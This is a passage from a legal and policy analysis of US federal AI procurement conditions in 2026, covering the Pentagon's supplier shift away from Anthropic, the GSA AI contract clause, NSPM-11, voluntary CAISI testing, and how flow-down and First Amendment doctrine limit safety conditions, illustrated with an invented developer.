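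Two months later, Congress knew little more. On July 6, 2026, Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had provided no details of the contracts, except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes the companies had proposed. She also asked whether all eight had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's and xAI's terms had changed since February. Her other questions were about the safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the tests the Pentagon uses to compare models, and why it chose Reflection, a company with no public model. She set a deadline of July 20, but no public reply was found.

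According to the Altoona Mirror (2026), one contractor said that its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. This suggests that the eight companies may have negotiated different terms. Other transaction agreements would allow that, but the Pentagon has not disclosed whether it used them here. If the terms do differ, the government might have to negotiate any new safety condition separately with each company.

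Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and that it expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by the software company Palantir, were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. There is no comparable public evidence that models from Nvidia or Reflection are in use on classified networks.

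Unclassified work goes through a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

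Anthropic may still have some federal users. Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the company's model with advanced cyber capabilities, despite the ban. The Pentagon has not announced whether it ended the 2025 prototype agreement, which was due to run until July 2027. A federal appeals court upheld a designation of the company as a supply-chain risk on September 25, 2026, so new defense work is unlikely for now.

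### Who sells to the government

Four developers on the comparison list had a CDAO award in 2025. The May 2026 agreements raise the number of announced defense suppliers to eight of seventeen, or 47 percent, if Anthropic's 2025 agreement still counts and the unfinished deals became contracts. Meta has only the civilian arrangement for Llama. It holds a stake in Scale AI, which won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), but that stake does not make Meta a party to the contract.

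Some developers on the list may sell only through a reseller or cloud company, but none could be confirmed to do so. CDAO gives military staff access to many models through other companies' products, including Maven and Ask Sage, which runs a workspace for the Army. CDAO did not name the models in its announcement. Claude was on classified networks through Maven, so Anthropic reached the Pentagon indirectly as well as through its own agreement.

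In the table, "none found" means that no agreement appeared in award notices or press reports. An agreement may still exist, because some contracts are classified and a reseller's contract may not name the developer. The table separates Microsoft's and Amazon's long-standing sales of cloud services to civilian agencies from sales of their own models.

| Developer | Direct defense agreement | Direct civilian agreement | Reseller or cloud route | Latest known status |
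|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 prototype | GSA, 2025 | Maven, until 2026 | Pentagon replacing its models; GSA offer unclear |
| OpenAI | 2025 prototype; Cyber Command; classified networks | GSA, 2025 and 2026 | Maven | Prototype due to end June 2027; GSA deal December 2028 |
| Google | 2025 prototype; logistics cloud; classified networks | GSA, 2025 | Carahsoft | Prototype due to end July 2027; renewal of GSA price not found |
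| SpaceX (xAI) | 2025 prototype; classified networks | GSA, 2025 | Maven | Prototype due to end July 2027; GSA deal March 2027 |
| Meta | None found | GSA arrangement for Llama; no price found | None confirmed | Unclear whether it involves any sale |
| Microsoft | Classified networks; earlier prototype agreements | Cloud and software; none found for its own models | None confirmed | Final classified-network contract not confirmed |
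| Amazon | Classified networks | Cloud; none found for its own models | None confirmed | Final classified-network contract not confirmed |
| Nvidia | Classified networks | None found | None confirmed | Final contract not confirmed |
| Reflection AI | Classified networks | None found | None confirmed | Final contract not confirmed; no public model by July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None found | None found | None found | – |
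| Safe Superintelligence | None found | None found | None found | – |
| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | – |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | None found | – |
| Alibaba | None found | None found | None found | – |
| Moonshot AI | None found | None found | None found | – |
| Z.ai | None found | None found | None found | – |
| Tencent | None found | None found | None found | – |

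## What do the conditions now in force require?

Most conditions that AI suppliers now accept protect the government's data and its uninterrupted use of the models it buys. Few deal with the kind of safety that the state laws address, and those few apply only to the product that an agency receives. The GSA clause, which covers contracts for large language models (LLMs), is the most detailed. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies follow a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, and the Energy Department has written its own clause on political neutrality. Developers can also volunteer their models for government testing before release. This arrangement comes closest to a frontier safety rule, but no contract is known to require it.

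### From the March draft to the final GSA clause

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, shortly after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. That order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon reportedly insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft would have put a similar demand into civilian contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". But vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights.

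This exception narrowed the no-refusal rule. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or block them with filters and instructions around the model. If Northgate, the invented developer, had sold its model Heron under the draft, it would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy against malware questions, but it could have kept a refusal that Heron had learned in training. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that vendors can't easily separate trained refusals from the filters and instructions around a model, and that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies". An agency and a vendor could also have agreed on different license terms in an individual order.

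Vendors would also have had to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with a regulatory framework other than the federal government's. The wording arguably covered state laws such as SB 53.

GSA's second draft, released on June 17, dropped the any-lawful-purpose license and the no-refusal rule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also added an exception for trade secrets when vendors document their systems, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA invited comments until August 3 (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026) and received more than 75. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies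 that still had major objections (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA issued the final text on September 28 in an updated memorandum, RGO-2026-01, and made it mandatory from October 19. The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its published regulations for a whole class of contracts before completing a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, and contracting officers must use it in new solicitations. They may add it to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor gets something of value in return.

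So the clause did not automatically become part of the 2025 OneGov deals, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's newer terms, which began on October 1, include it. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of standing contracts, on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA's rules do not cover the Pentagon's own prototype agreements.

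### What the final clause requires

The clause applies when an agency buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature, and the LLM receives or produces government data. Office software with a built-in AI assistant can qualify. The June draft had exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, according to PilieroMazza (2026). The clause is now automatically removed from a contract if the agency neither needs nor uses the LLM function and the LLM processes no government data.

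The clause also does not apply if the contractor uses LLMs only in its own internal systems, so Northgate's unreleased model Osprey would normally be exempt. A contracting officer can apparently identify internal tools that the clause should cover anyway. An agency that knew about Osprey might try to use this power, but most of the clause's duties make sense only for a system that handles government data.

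**Notice of violations.** A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. This requirement is much narrower than a duty to report safety incidents. Northgate would have to report mishandling an agency's files, but probably not a criminal's use of the commercial version of Heron in a cyberattack, because the attack would not violate Northgate's contract.

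**Notice of weaker guardrails.** The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or makes the output less accurate or useful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harmful effects. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If Northgate loosened a filter on March 1 and its staff recognized the effect on March 10, the notice would be due on March 17. The agency might have used the weaker version for 16 days by then. Northgate would not need permission for the change, and it would be the first to judge whether the change was material.

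**Testing.** The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, which could include whether a model helps users write malware. But the tests cover the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. To assess what a model could do if stolen, evaluators usually need a version without its filters, and they need it before release. The March draft required contractors to provide the tools for automated testing, while the final clause requires only "best efforts" to do so.

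**Suspension and termination.** The government can suspend its use of an LLM at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. Neither version would stop the developer from selling the model to anyone else. If an agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay some of the cost of removing the system. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA capped this liability at 25 percent of the affected order, which would be 25 cents on one of the $1 orders of 2025.

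**Continuity.** Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days. These terms mainly prevent disruption, but an agency could also use the overlap to check whether the new model is less safe.

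When a model works through several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of its recorded actions, the models that handled the work and the sources it retrieved. This duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. The text states that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the feature does not exist when the agency signs the contract, the contractor may make best efforts to develop it and offer a substitute in the meantime.

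Most of the remaining duties limit who may see government data and what happens to it. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete the data, along with copies, backups and the weights of any model fine-tuned for the agency. The clause covers government data even if it isn't secret. It also protects records that together reveal an agency's nonpublic activities or priorities, such as a pattern of questions to a chatbot. These terms take precedence over the contractor's ordinary terms of service.

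The contractor must document the deletion in writing. The March draft had required it to *certify* deletion, but GSA's regulations generally forbid mandatory certifications unless a federal statute allows them. The same restriction could affect a safety clause requiring developers to certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. GSA would have to check that it had the authority to require this, or ask for documents and notices instead.

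### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

The president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It directs national security agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so the policy binds a company only when an agency puts it into a contract.

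Under this wording, the vendor must not have an off switch at all, so a promise never to use one would not be enough. A model that runs on the vendor's own servers would have trouble meeting this standard, but a copy on a classified network that the vendor cannot reach could meet it more easily.

The government argues that a military unit planning an operation around a model could be in danger if the supplier withdrew the model halfway through. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House says it aims to get advanced, reliable systems to military and intelligence personnel while ensuring that they use them responsibly. The memorandum requires agencies to test the systems they adopt and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that someone can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. By contrast, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on civilian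 purchases only encourages testing.

But the policy also removes a safety measure. If Northgate discovered a serious flaw in Heron after the Pentagon had installed it, the company could warn the Pentagon and offer a repair, but it could not install the repair or withdraw the model without approval. An agency would presumably accept a fix for an obvious defect, but a disagreement over use, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, would be harder to resolve. It is also unclear whether a model that refuses an order "prevents use" of the system. If agencies decide that it does, they could demand models with fewer refusals, much as GSA tried to do in March.

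The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does require lawful use, forbid unauthorized surveillance and make commanders responsible for compliance. Those provisions leave the government to police its own use of the models, while the limits Anthropic wanted would have given the supplier a role in policing it.

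NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This provision also covers subcontractors. An agency head can waive it for up to a year for reasons such as an operational need, but must report the waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct or limit it to conduct under a particular contract, so the provision is the closest thing in current federal policy to a company-wide condition. However, it enforces the administration's policies on availability, control and ideological bias, so a developer that never tested its unreleased models for catastrophic risks would not obviously violate it.

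Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will translate these policies into contract requirements. Outsiders may not see all of them, because the memorandum called for a classified annex by early September.

### The budget office memos and political neutrality

Several of these requirements began as instructions from OMB. GSA wrote its clause to carry out OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). That explains much of the clause's emphasis on data, privacy and dependence on one vendor. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that one of the memorandum's tests for AI inside another product is whether the product has substantial purposes other than AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, on agencies' use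 of AI, requires them to complete impact assessments. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to supply information for those assessments.

OMB also issued guidance on "unbiased AI principles" after the 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In the March draft, GSA described the principles as truthfulness and political neutrality. Vendors had to make commercial efforts to build systems that answered factual questions accurately, acknowledged uncertainty and did not favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

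The final GSA clause omits this list. A contractor must instead use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Training happens long before an agency places an order, so this duty applies to earlier stages of a developer's work than most of the others do. Contractors must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request.

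Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but objects to the test for "unsolicited ideological content". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that officials could label content ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still pressure vendors, though the shorter text gives them less room to do so. GSA answered that it had used the comments to clarify the duties, reduce duplicate work and make the clause more practical for commercial companies. This does not resolve McSherry's objection, because the passages she criticizes still do not define "unsolicited ideological content". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees improvements but thinks some terms could still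 keep technology companies out of the government market.

The Energy Department has been stricter. An acquisition letter directs its contracting officers to put a clause on unbiased AI in applicable solicitations and contracts, and warns that noncompliance may lead to termination. Tillipman notes that subcontractors at every level must accept the clause. The department has also declared that compliance is material, which could lead to False Claims Act suits. No federal agency is known to have done the same for a requirement to test for catastrophic risk.

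### Voluntary testing before release

The government gets access to unreleased frontier models mainly through developers' agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two original agreements to match the administration's AI plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

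Five of the seventeen developers on the comparison list (29 percent) had therefore joined by May, including all three in the narrow group. All five have also had agreements to supply the government, so voluntary testing reached no developer outside the federal market.

The June 2026 executive order added a second arrangement, which gives the government access to a covered frontier model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers can help choose those partners, whose early access is meant to improve the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days. Tillipman reports that the White House canceled a planned signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, and the president signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

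Within days, OpenAI promised to provide early access to its covered models. Anthropic praised the order, which does not commit it to taking part. Tillipman thinks companies had reason to welcome a voluntary system because they could help write its terms and wanted to keep their federal business. They had also just seen a contract dispute hurt Anthropic.

The order set an August 1 deadline for the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The administration had still not published the framework's details by mid-October, so outsiders lacked an official list of participants and a clear account of what the government does with its access. CAISI continued its testing, but its work has also become harder to follow. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the office to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

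### Three routes from voluntary to required

Tillipman describes three ways voluntary testing could become a purchasing requirement. They differ in how much formal authority they need and how easily the public could see them.

The most visible proposal is a statute modeled on Section 508 that would let agencies buy frontier models only from developers that had submitted them for testing. A new president would find such a rule harder to remove, but no statute currently supports the framework.

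The executive branch could also act alone, through a presidential order, OMB instructions and agency clauses. The unbiased AI principles have already followed this path, from a 2025 executive order to the Energy Department's clause. The last step can be quick, as the GSA clause became mandatory only three weeks after its text was final. Industry and civil liberties groups had two chances to comment on earlier drafts, and the most contested terms were dropped or weakened. A mandatory testing clause would probably attract at least as much opposition.

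Finally, an agency could require or reward participation when it makes an individual purchase. A contracting officer could also consider participation when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. Large contractors could then ask the same of the developers that supply them. This route needs no new regulation, and the public might learn about it only from scattered solicitations.

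Agencies have a practical reason to favor developers that take part, because purchasing officials don't want to be responsible for choosing a model that causes a major attack. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, the platform agencies use to try out AI. The executive order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal, state and local authorities obtain security tools, which may include covered frontier models. Developers could come to see a completed assessment as a credential for this market.

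This is still a prediction. No public solicitation appears to require participation in the June framework, and published accounts of the GSA clause mention no such requirement. Classified solicitations could differ. Tillipman herself objects to making the current framework compulsory in practice, because a developer could lose business under a classified standard that it has no clear right to challenge. She proposes that CAISI publish common standards, that accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and that the National Security Agency supply the classified details about threats.

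### Comparison with California's duties

The table compares these conditions with the duties in California's SB 53. "None found" means the published accounts of a condition describe no comparable duty.

| SB 53 duty for large developers | GSA clause | NSPM-11 | Energy Department clause | June order and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | None found | None | None found | None found |
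| Assess catastrophic risks | Agency may test the delivered system | Agencies must test systems they adopt | None found | Voluntary tests, some before release |
| Address risks from internal use | Internal tools normally exempt | None | None found | Voluntary access may include unreleased models |
| Protect unreleased model weights | None found | Voluntary security partnerships | None found | None found |
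| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 72 hours for violations of the clause; seven days for weaker guardrails | None | None found | None found |
| Protect employees who report dangers | None found | None | None found | None found |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Suspension or termination; capped removal costs | Termination | Termination; possible False Claims Act liability | No penalty in the order |

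Current conditions mainly protect data and availability, with the exception of political neutrality, which has some of the strongest enforcement language. The GSA clause also contains substantive safety terms. Seven-day notices could reveal that a vendor has weakened its guardrails, and an agency can test for almost anything. But a developer could comply with every GSA duty and still keep a dangerous unreleased model secret from the government.

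Whether federal conditions restrict a vendor's own safety limits depends on the buyer. GSA's March draft restricted them, but its final clause does not do so expressly. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks allow all "lawful operational use", and NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling a system. A vendor may still negotiate exceptions, as OpenAI says it has.

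These defense terms could conflict with California's SB 53. Northgate might promise, in the safety framework the law requires, to withdraw a dangerous model from every customer. If Northgate could not disable the military's copy under its Pentagon contract, it would need the Pentagon's help to keep that promise. The federal contract would prevail, so the military could keep using a model that Northgate had withdrawn everywhere else.

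## How far into a company and down its supply chain can a condition go?

A condition can reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. The GSA clause covers such a developer if it handles government data, whether or not it trained the model. Extending a condition to everything a developer trains raises other legal problems. The First Amendment mainly limits requirements that make a company speak. A president who acts without Congress also needs authority under a 1949 procurement law, which courts have interpreted in conflicting ways.

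### A model three contracts away from the agency

Suppose the Energy Department wants an application that answers employees' questions about workplace safety rules. It orders one from an integrator, a company that assembles software from other companies' products, under the integrator's standing contract with GSA. The application sends each question through a cloud provider to Heron, the model made by the invented developer Northgate.

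Three agreements connect the department to Northgate. The department has a contract with the integrator, the integrator has a service agreement with the cloud provider, and the cloud provider licenses Heron from Northgate. If Northgate does something wrong, the government's contract claim is against the integrator.

The integrator must pass the GSA clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier, at any level, that provides something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The cloud provider fits this definition because the employees' questions pass through its servers.

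The clause may not apply to Northgate, which built Heron. If the cloud provider runs its own copy of Heron and sends Northgate no questions or logs, Northgate handles no government data. If Heron runs on Northgate's servers, or Northgate's staff review the logs for misuse, the clause applies to Northgate too.

GSA's earlier drafts would have covered Northgate in both situations. The March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined a "service provider" as a company outside the contract that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system. The June draft replaced that category with four roles, each with its own flow-down clause, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). One was "LLM developer", which the law firm Alston & Bird summarizes as a party that designs, trains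 and publishes models.

Nvidia objected. Will reports that one of its executives wrote to GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause follows that principle, which makes sense for a clause about protecting data. A safety duty would have to apply to the model's developer, because only the company that trained Heron can report how it tested the model during development or how it protected the original weights.

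The Energy Department clause has no data test. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directs contractors to put the clause in all subcontracts at every level. Although the clause is mainly about political neutrality, some of its duties concern safety. Northgate would have to give advance notice of safety policy changes likely to affect the safety of the answers employees receive. On request, it would also have to describe its pre-deployment red-teaming of Heron (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Flow-down can therefore reach work that a developer did before the government became a customer.

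But the Energy Department clause covers only systems provided under the contract. Northgate would also report to the company above it in the chain, because each subcontract replaces the government's contracting officer with the contractor's own representatives. The department has exempted the contracts under which companies and universities run its national laboratories, saying the policy is difficult to apply to research. And the clause does not define "subcontractor", so Northgate could argue that a standard license to a cloud company isn't a subcontract.

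| Company | Contract with the government? | GSA clause | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Yes | Applies directly | Applies directly |
| Cloud provider running Heron | No | Integrator must pass it on | Integrator must pass it on |
| Northgate, if it handles no government data | No | No flow-down required | Applies if the license counts as a subcontract |
| Northgate, if Heron runs on its own servers | No | Flow-down required | Applies if the license counts as a subcontract |

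### If the developer refuses

Northgate might refuse. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft's flow-downs would not work for this reason. The coalition, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, told GSA that the major model providers will not negotiate their standard terms and do not write attestations for individual customers' contracts. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the bargaining problem is plausible, because a small integrator brings in a tiny share of a frontier developer's revenue and cannot easily threaten to leave.

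GSA partly met the objection. The integrator now only has to make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it can use flow-downs, attestations and records of its own checks to show compliance. But it is still responsible for carrying out the clause. The coalition had asked for a safe harbor to protect a contractor when a model provider refuses to cooperate, and published accounts of the final clause do not mention one.

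If Northgate hosts Heron and rejects the GSA terms, the integrator can switch to another model or turn down the order. It can also ask the cloud provider to run its own copy of Heron. This protects the government data, but Northgate no longer handles it, so the flow-down requirement no longer applies to the developer.

Moving the model would not solve the problem under the Energy Department clause. That clause also has no "best efforts" exception for flow-downs, so an integrator that signed without Northgate's agreement could be in breach from the first day. The department could then withhold payment, suspend the application or end the contract, but it could not order Northgate to do anything.

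The coalition suggested that GSA instead negotiate terms with the frontier developers itself and publish a list of those that accept, so that each integrator would not have to bargain alone. This would suit a safety condition better, because there are so few developers that GSA would need few agreements, and the government could enforce them directly. GSA's 2025 OneGov deals with four of these developers are a precedent.

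### Why contractors pass duties on anyway

Even where no clause requires a contractor to pass its obligations down to suppliers, the risk of False Claims Act suits gives it reason to demand promises from them. Tillipman expects contractors to write duties on incident reporting, audits, the origin of models and the use of government data into subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms for automated access to models.

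Suppose the integrator charges $2 million for the application and certifies that Heron passed a required test for dangerous cyber capabilities. If Northgate never ran the test and that makes the application worthless to the agency, triple damages could reach $6 million, plus penalties.

The False Claims Act punishes knowing falsehoods, which include those made with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. An integrator that Northgate deceived would have a good defense if it had asked for test records and checked them sensibly, and a weaker one if it had never asked. The integrator's lawyers would therefore want a written assurance from the cloud provider, which would want one from Northgate. Each company would probably also ask the next to cover its losses if the assurance proved false.

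The act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. Northgate could therefore owe the government damages even without a contract with it.

This pressure works only for duties in the main contract. An integrator that has certified nothing about Northgate's unreleased model, Osprey, has no reason under the False Claims Act to ask about it. The pressure also depends on whether the integrator can switch suppliers, because Northgate can refuse to give assurances as easily as it can refuse a flow-down.

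### What a condition on the product leaves out

Suppose Northgate accepts every term for Heron. Before the Energy Department's order, Northgate had already spent months training the model, let its engineers use it, and then sold it to businesses. A test at delivery can find a dangerous capability, but it cannot undo a theft of the weights during training or an accident while only Northgate's staff had access.

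The condition doesn't cover Osprey, because Northgate has never delivered it to anyone. It doesn't cover commercial models that no agency orders either, even if they are more capable than Heron. Northgate can also sell businesses a version of Heron with weaker filters than the government version has.

Product conditions can still have some effect on what a company sells to other customers. If Northgate uses the same weights for all its customers, any dangerous capability that a government test finds in the federal version is also in the commercial one. Northgate might then fix both, though it would have no contractual duty to fix the commercial version. It could also avoid unwelcome test results by offering agencies an older model.

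A company-wide condition would have to settle several points that a product condition can leave out:

- It would need to name the contractor's affiliates. OpenAI and Google signed their 2025 defense agreements through public-sector subsidiaries, which may not train any models.
- It would need to define the covered models without reference to what the government buys. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would do this and would include a model still in training.
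- Its testing duty would have to begin before the developer's own staff use a model for work such as writing code. A deadline tied to public release would never arrive for Osprey.
- It would need to give the government or an outside assessor access to records or models, because an agency cannot inspect something it has not received.
- It would have to say what happens when the contract ends. A one-year agreement could expire before the developer finishes training its next model.
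- It would need a remedy larger than the sale, such as exclusion from new contracts.

Procurement conditions have long reached beyond the goods and services an agency buys. From 1965 until January 2025, Executive Order 11246 barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment throughout the company, not only on federal projects, and required larger contractors to write affirmative action plans. A company-wide AI condition would extend this practice to a new subject.

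### Free speech limits on conditions

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not require a recipient to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit, even if it had no obligation to offer the benefit. The leading modern statement of the doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), which concerned grants for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad.

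Congress had attached two conditions to the money. Groups could not spend it on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they needed prostitutes' trust to prevent infections. They challenged only the policy requirement, and the Court struck it down six to two.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a recipient who dislikes a condition can normally decline the money. But he distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the program. A group that declared its opposition to prostitution while spending federal money could not then take the contrary view "on its own time and dime".

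The Court contrasted this with *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which it had upheld rules for federally funded family planning projects. Under those rules, the projects could not advocate abortion, but the organizations that ran them could do so through separate programs.

Roberts acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of condition is "hardly clear", because the government can always redefine a program to include the condition. For example, an agency could declare that it was buying "AI from responsible developers" instead of AI, and treat everything a developer does as part of the purchase. The Court has said it will not always accept such redefinitions. According to Roberts, the dissent would have found a problem only if a condition was irrelevant to the program's objectives or actually coercive, and perhaps not always then. Most company-wide safety duties would easily pass that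 test.

*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) is more helpful to the government. Some law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the exclusion of openly gay people from the armed forces. Congress required universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose certain federal funds. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It reasoned that Congress could have ordered equal access directly, so it could also make access a condition of funding. It also found that the law regulated the schools' conduct, and that the speech it required, such as sending emails and notices for recruiters, was incidental to that.

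The First Amendment also protects contractors from losing an existing government contract in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. The Supreme Court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who often criticized the county commissioners. The hauler still had to prove that his criticism was the reason. The county could defend itself by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweighed his interest in speaking. Courts must defer to a government's reasonable view of its own interests.

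*Umbehr* left open whether the same protection covers companies bidding for new contracts. A developer that publicly attacked a proposed safety clause and then lost a competition would therefore have less certain protection than an existing supplier. Contractors may already be more cautious after the federal appeals court's ruling against Anthropic in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

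### Testing, publishing and early access

A duty to test the model that an agency receives is legally the safest of the likely conditions on AI safety. Like the rules in *Rust*, it applies to what the government is paying for. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court also allowed Congress to require internet filters in libraries that take federal money for internet access. Requiring guardrails on a chatbot that an agency buys looks similar, and Northgate could still offer other customers a version without them.

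A duty to publish a safety framework for all models is harder to defend, because it compels speech and covers models the government isn't buying. The government's best argument is that the framework would describe the company's own procedures. The groups in the HIV/AIDS case had to adopt the government's opinion, while Northgate could write that it considers catastrophic risks remote and explain how it tests for them anyway. Courts are also more willing to let governments require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products than opinions.

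Northgate could reply that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is neither factual nor uncontroversial. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A drafter could reduce the risk by asking for test procedures, security measures and results, and by letting companies file them confidentially with an agency. A clause requiring developers to state that advanced AI threatens humanity would be much closer to the pledge the Supreme Court struck down.

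A condition requiring pre-release access to every model mainly regulates conduct, so *Rumsfeld* would help the government. Letting officials test Osprey doesn't require Northgate to say anything. The constitutional problem grows if Northgate must also delay publication until the tests are complete, and grows further if it needs approval to publish. The condition would then start to resemble a prior restraint.

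Northgate might also object that testers would learn its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could not claim compensation over data it submitted to register a product when it knew in advance how the government could use the data. A developer that signed a clear access clause would probably have no claim either. If officials used the data in ways the clause ruled out, the developer would have a much better claim.

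Duties that affect speech are harder to extend to affiliates. The restriction in *Rust* survived partly because the organizations could still speak through separate programs. A condition that covers every affiliate would remove that option, but one that covers only a public-sector subsidiary may miss the company that trains the models. This is a further reason to base a company-wide condition on testing and security, which involve little speech. However, the Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations do not have the same First Amendment rights as American ones, as the Free Speech Center's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International Inc. II* explains.

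### How far a president can go alone

A condition can satisfy the First Amendment and still fail because no statute authorizes it. Presidents who set terms for contractors across the government usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" procurement system, and it lets presidents prescribe policies they consider necessary to carry it out.

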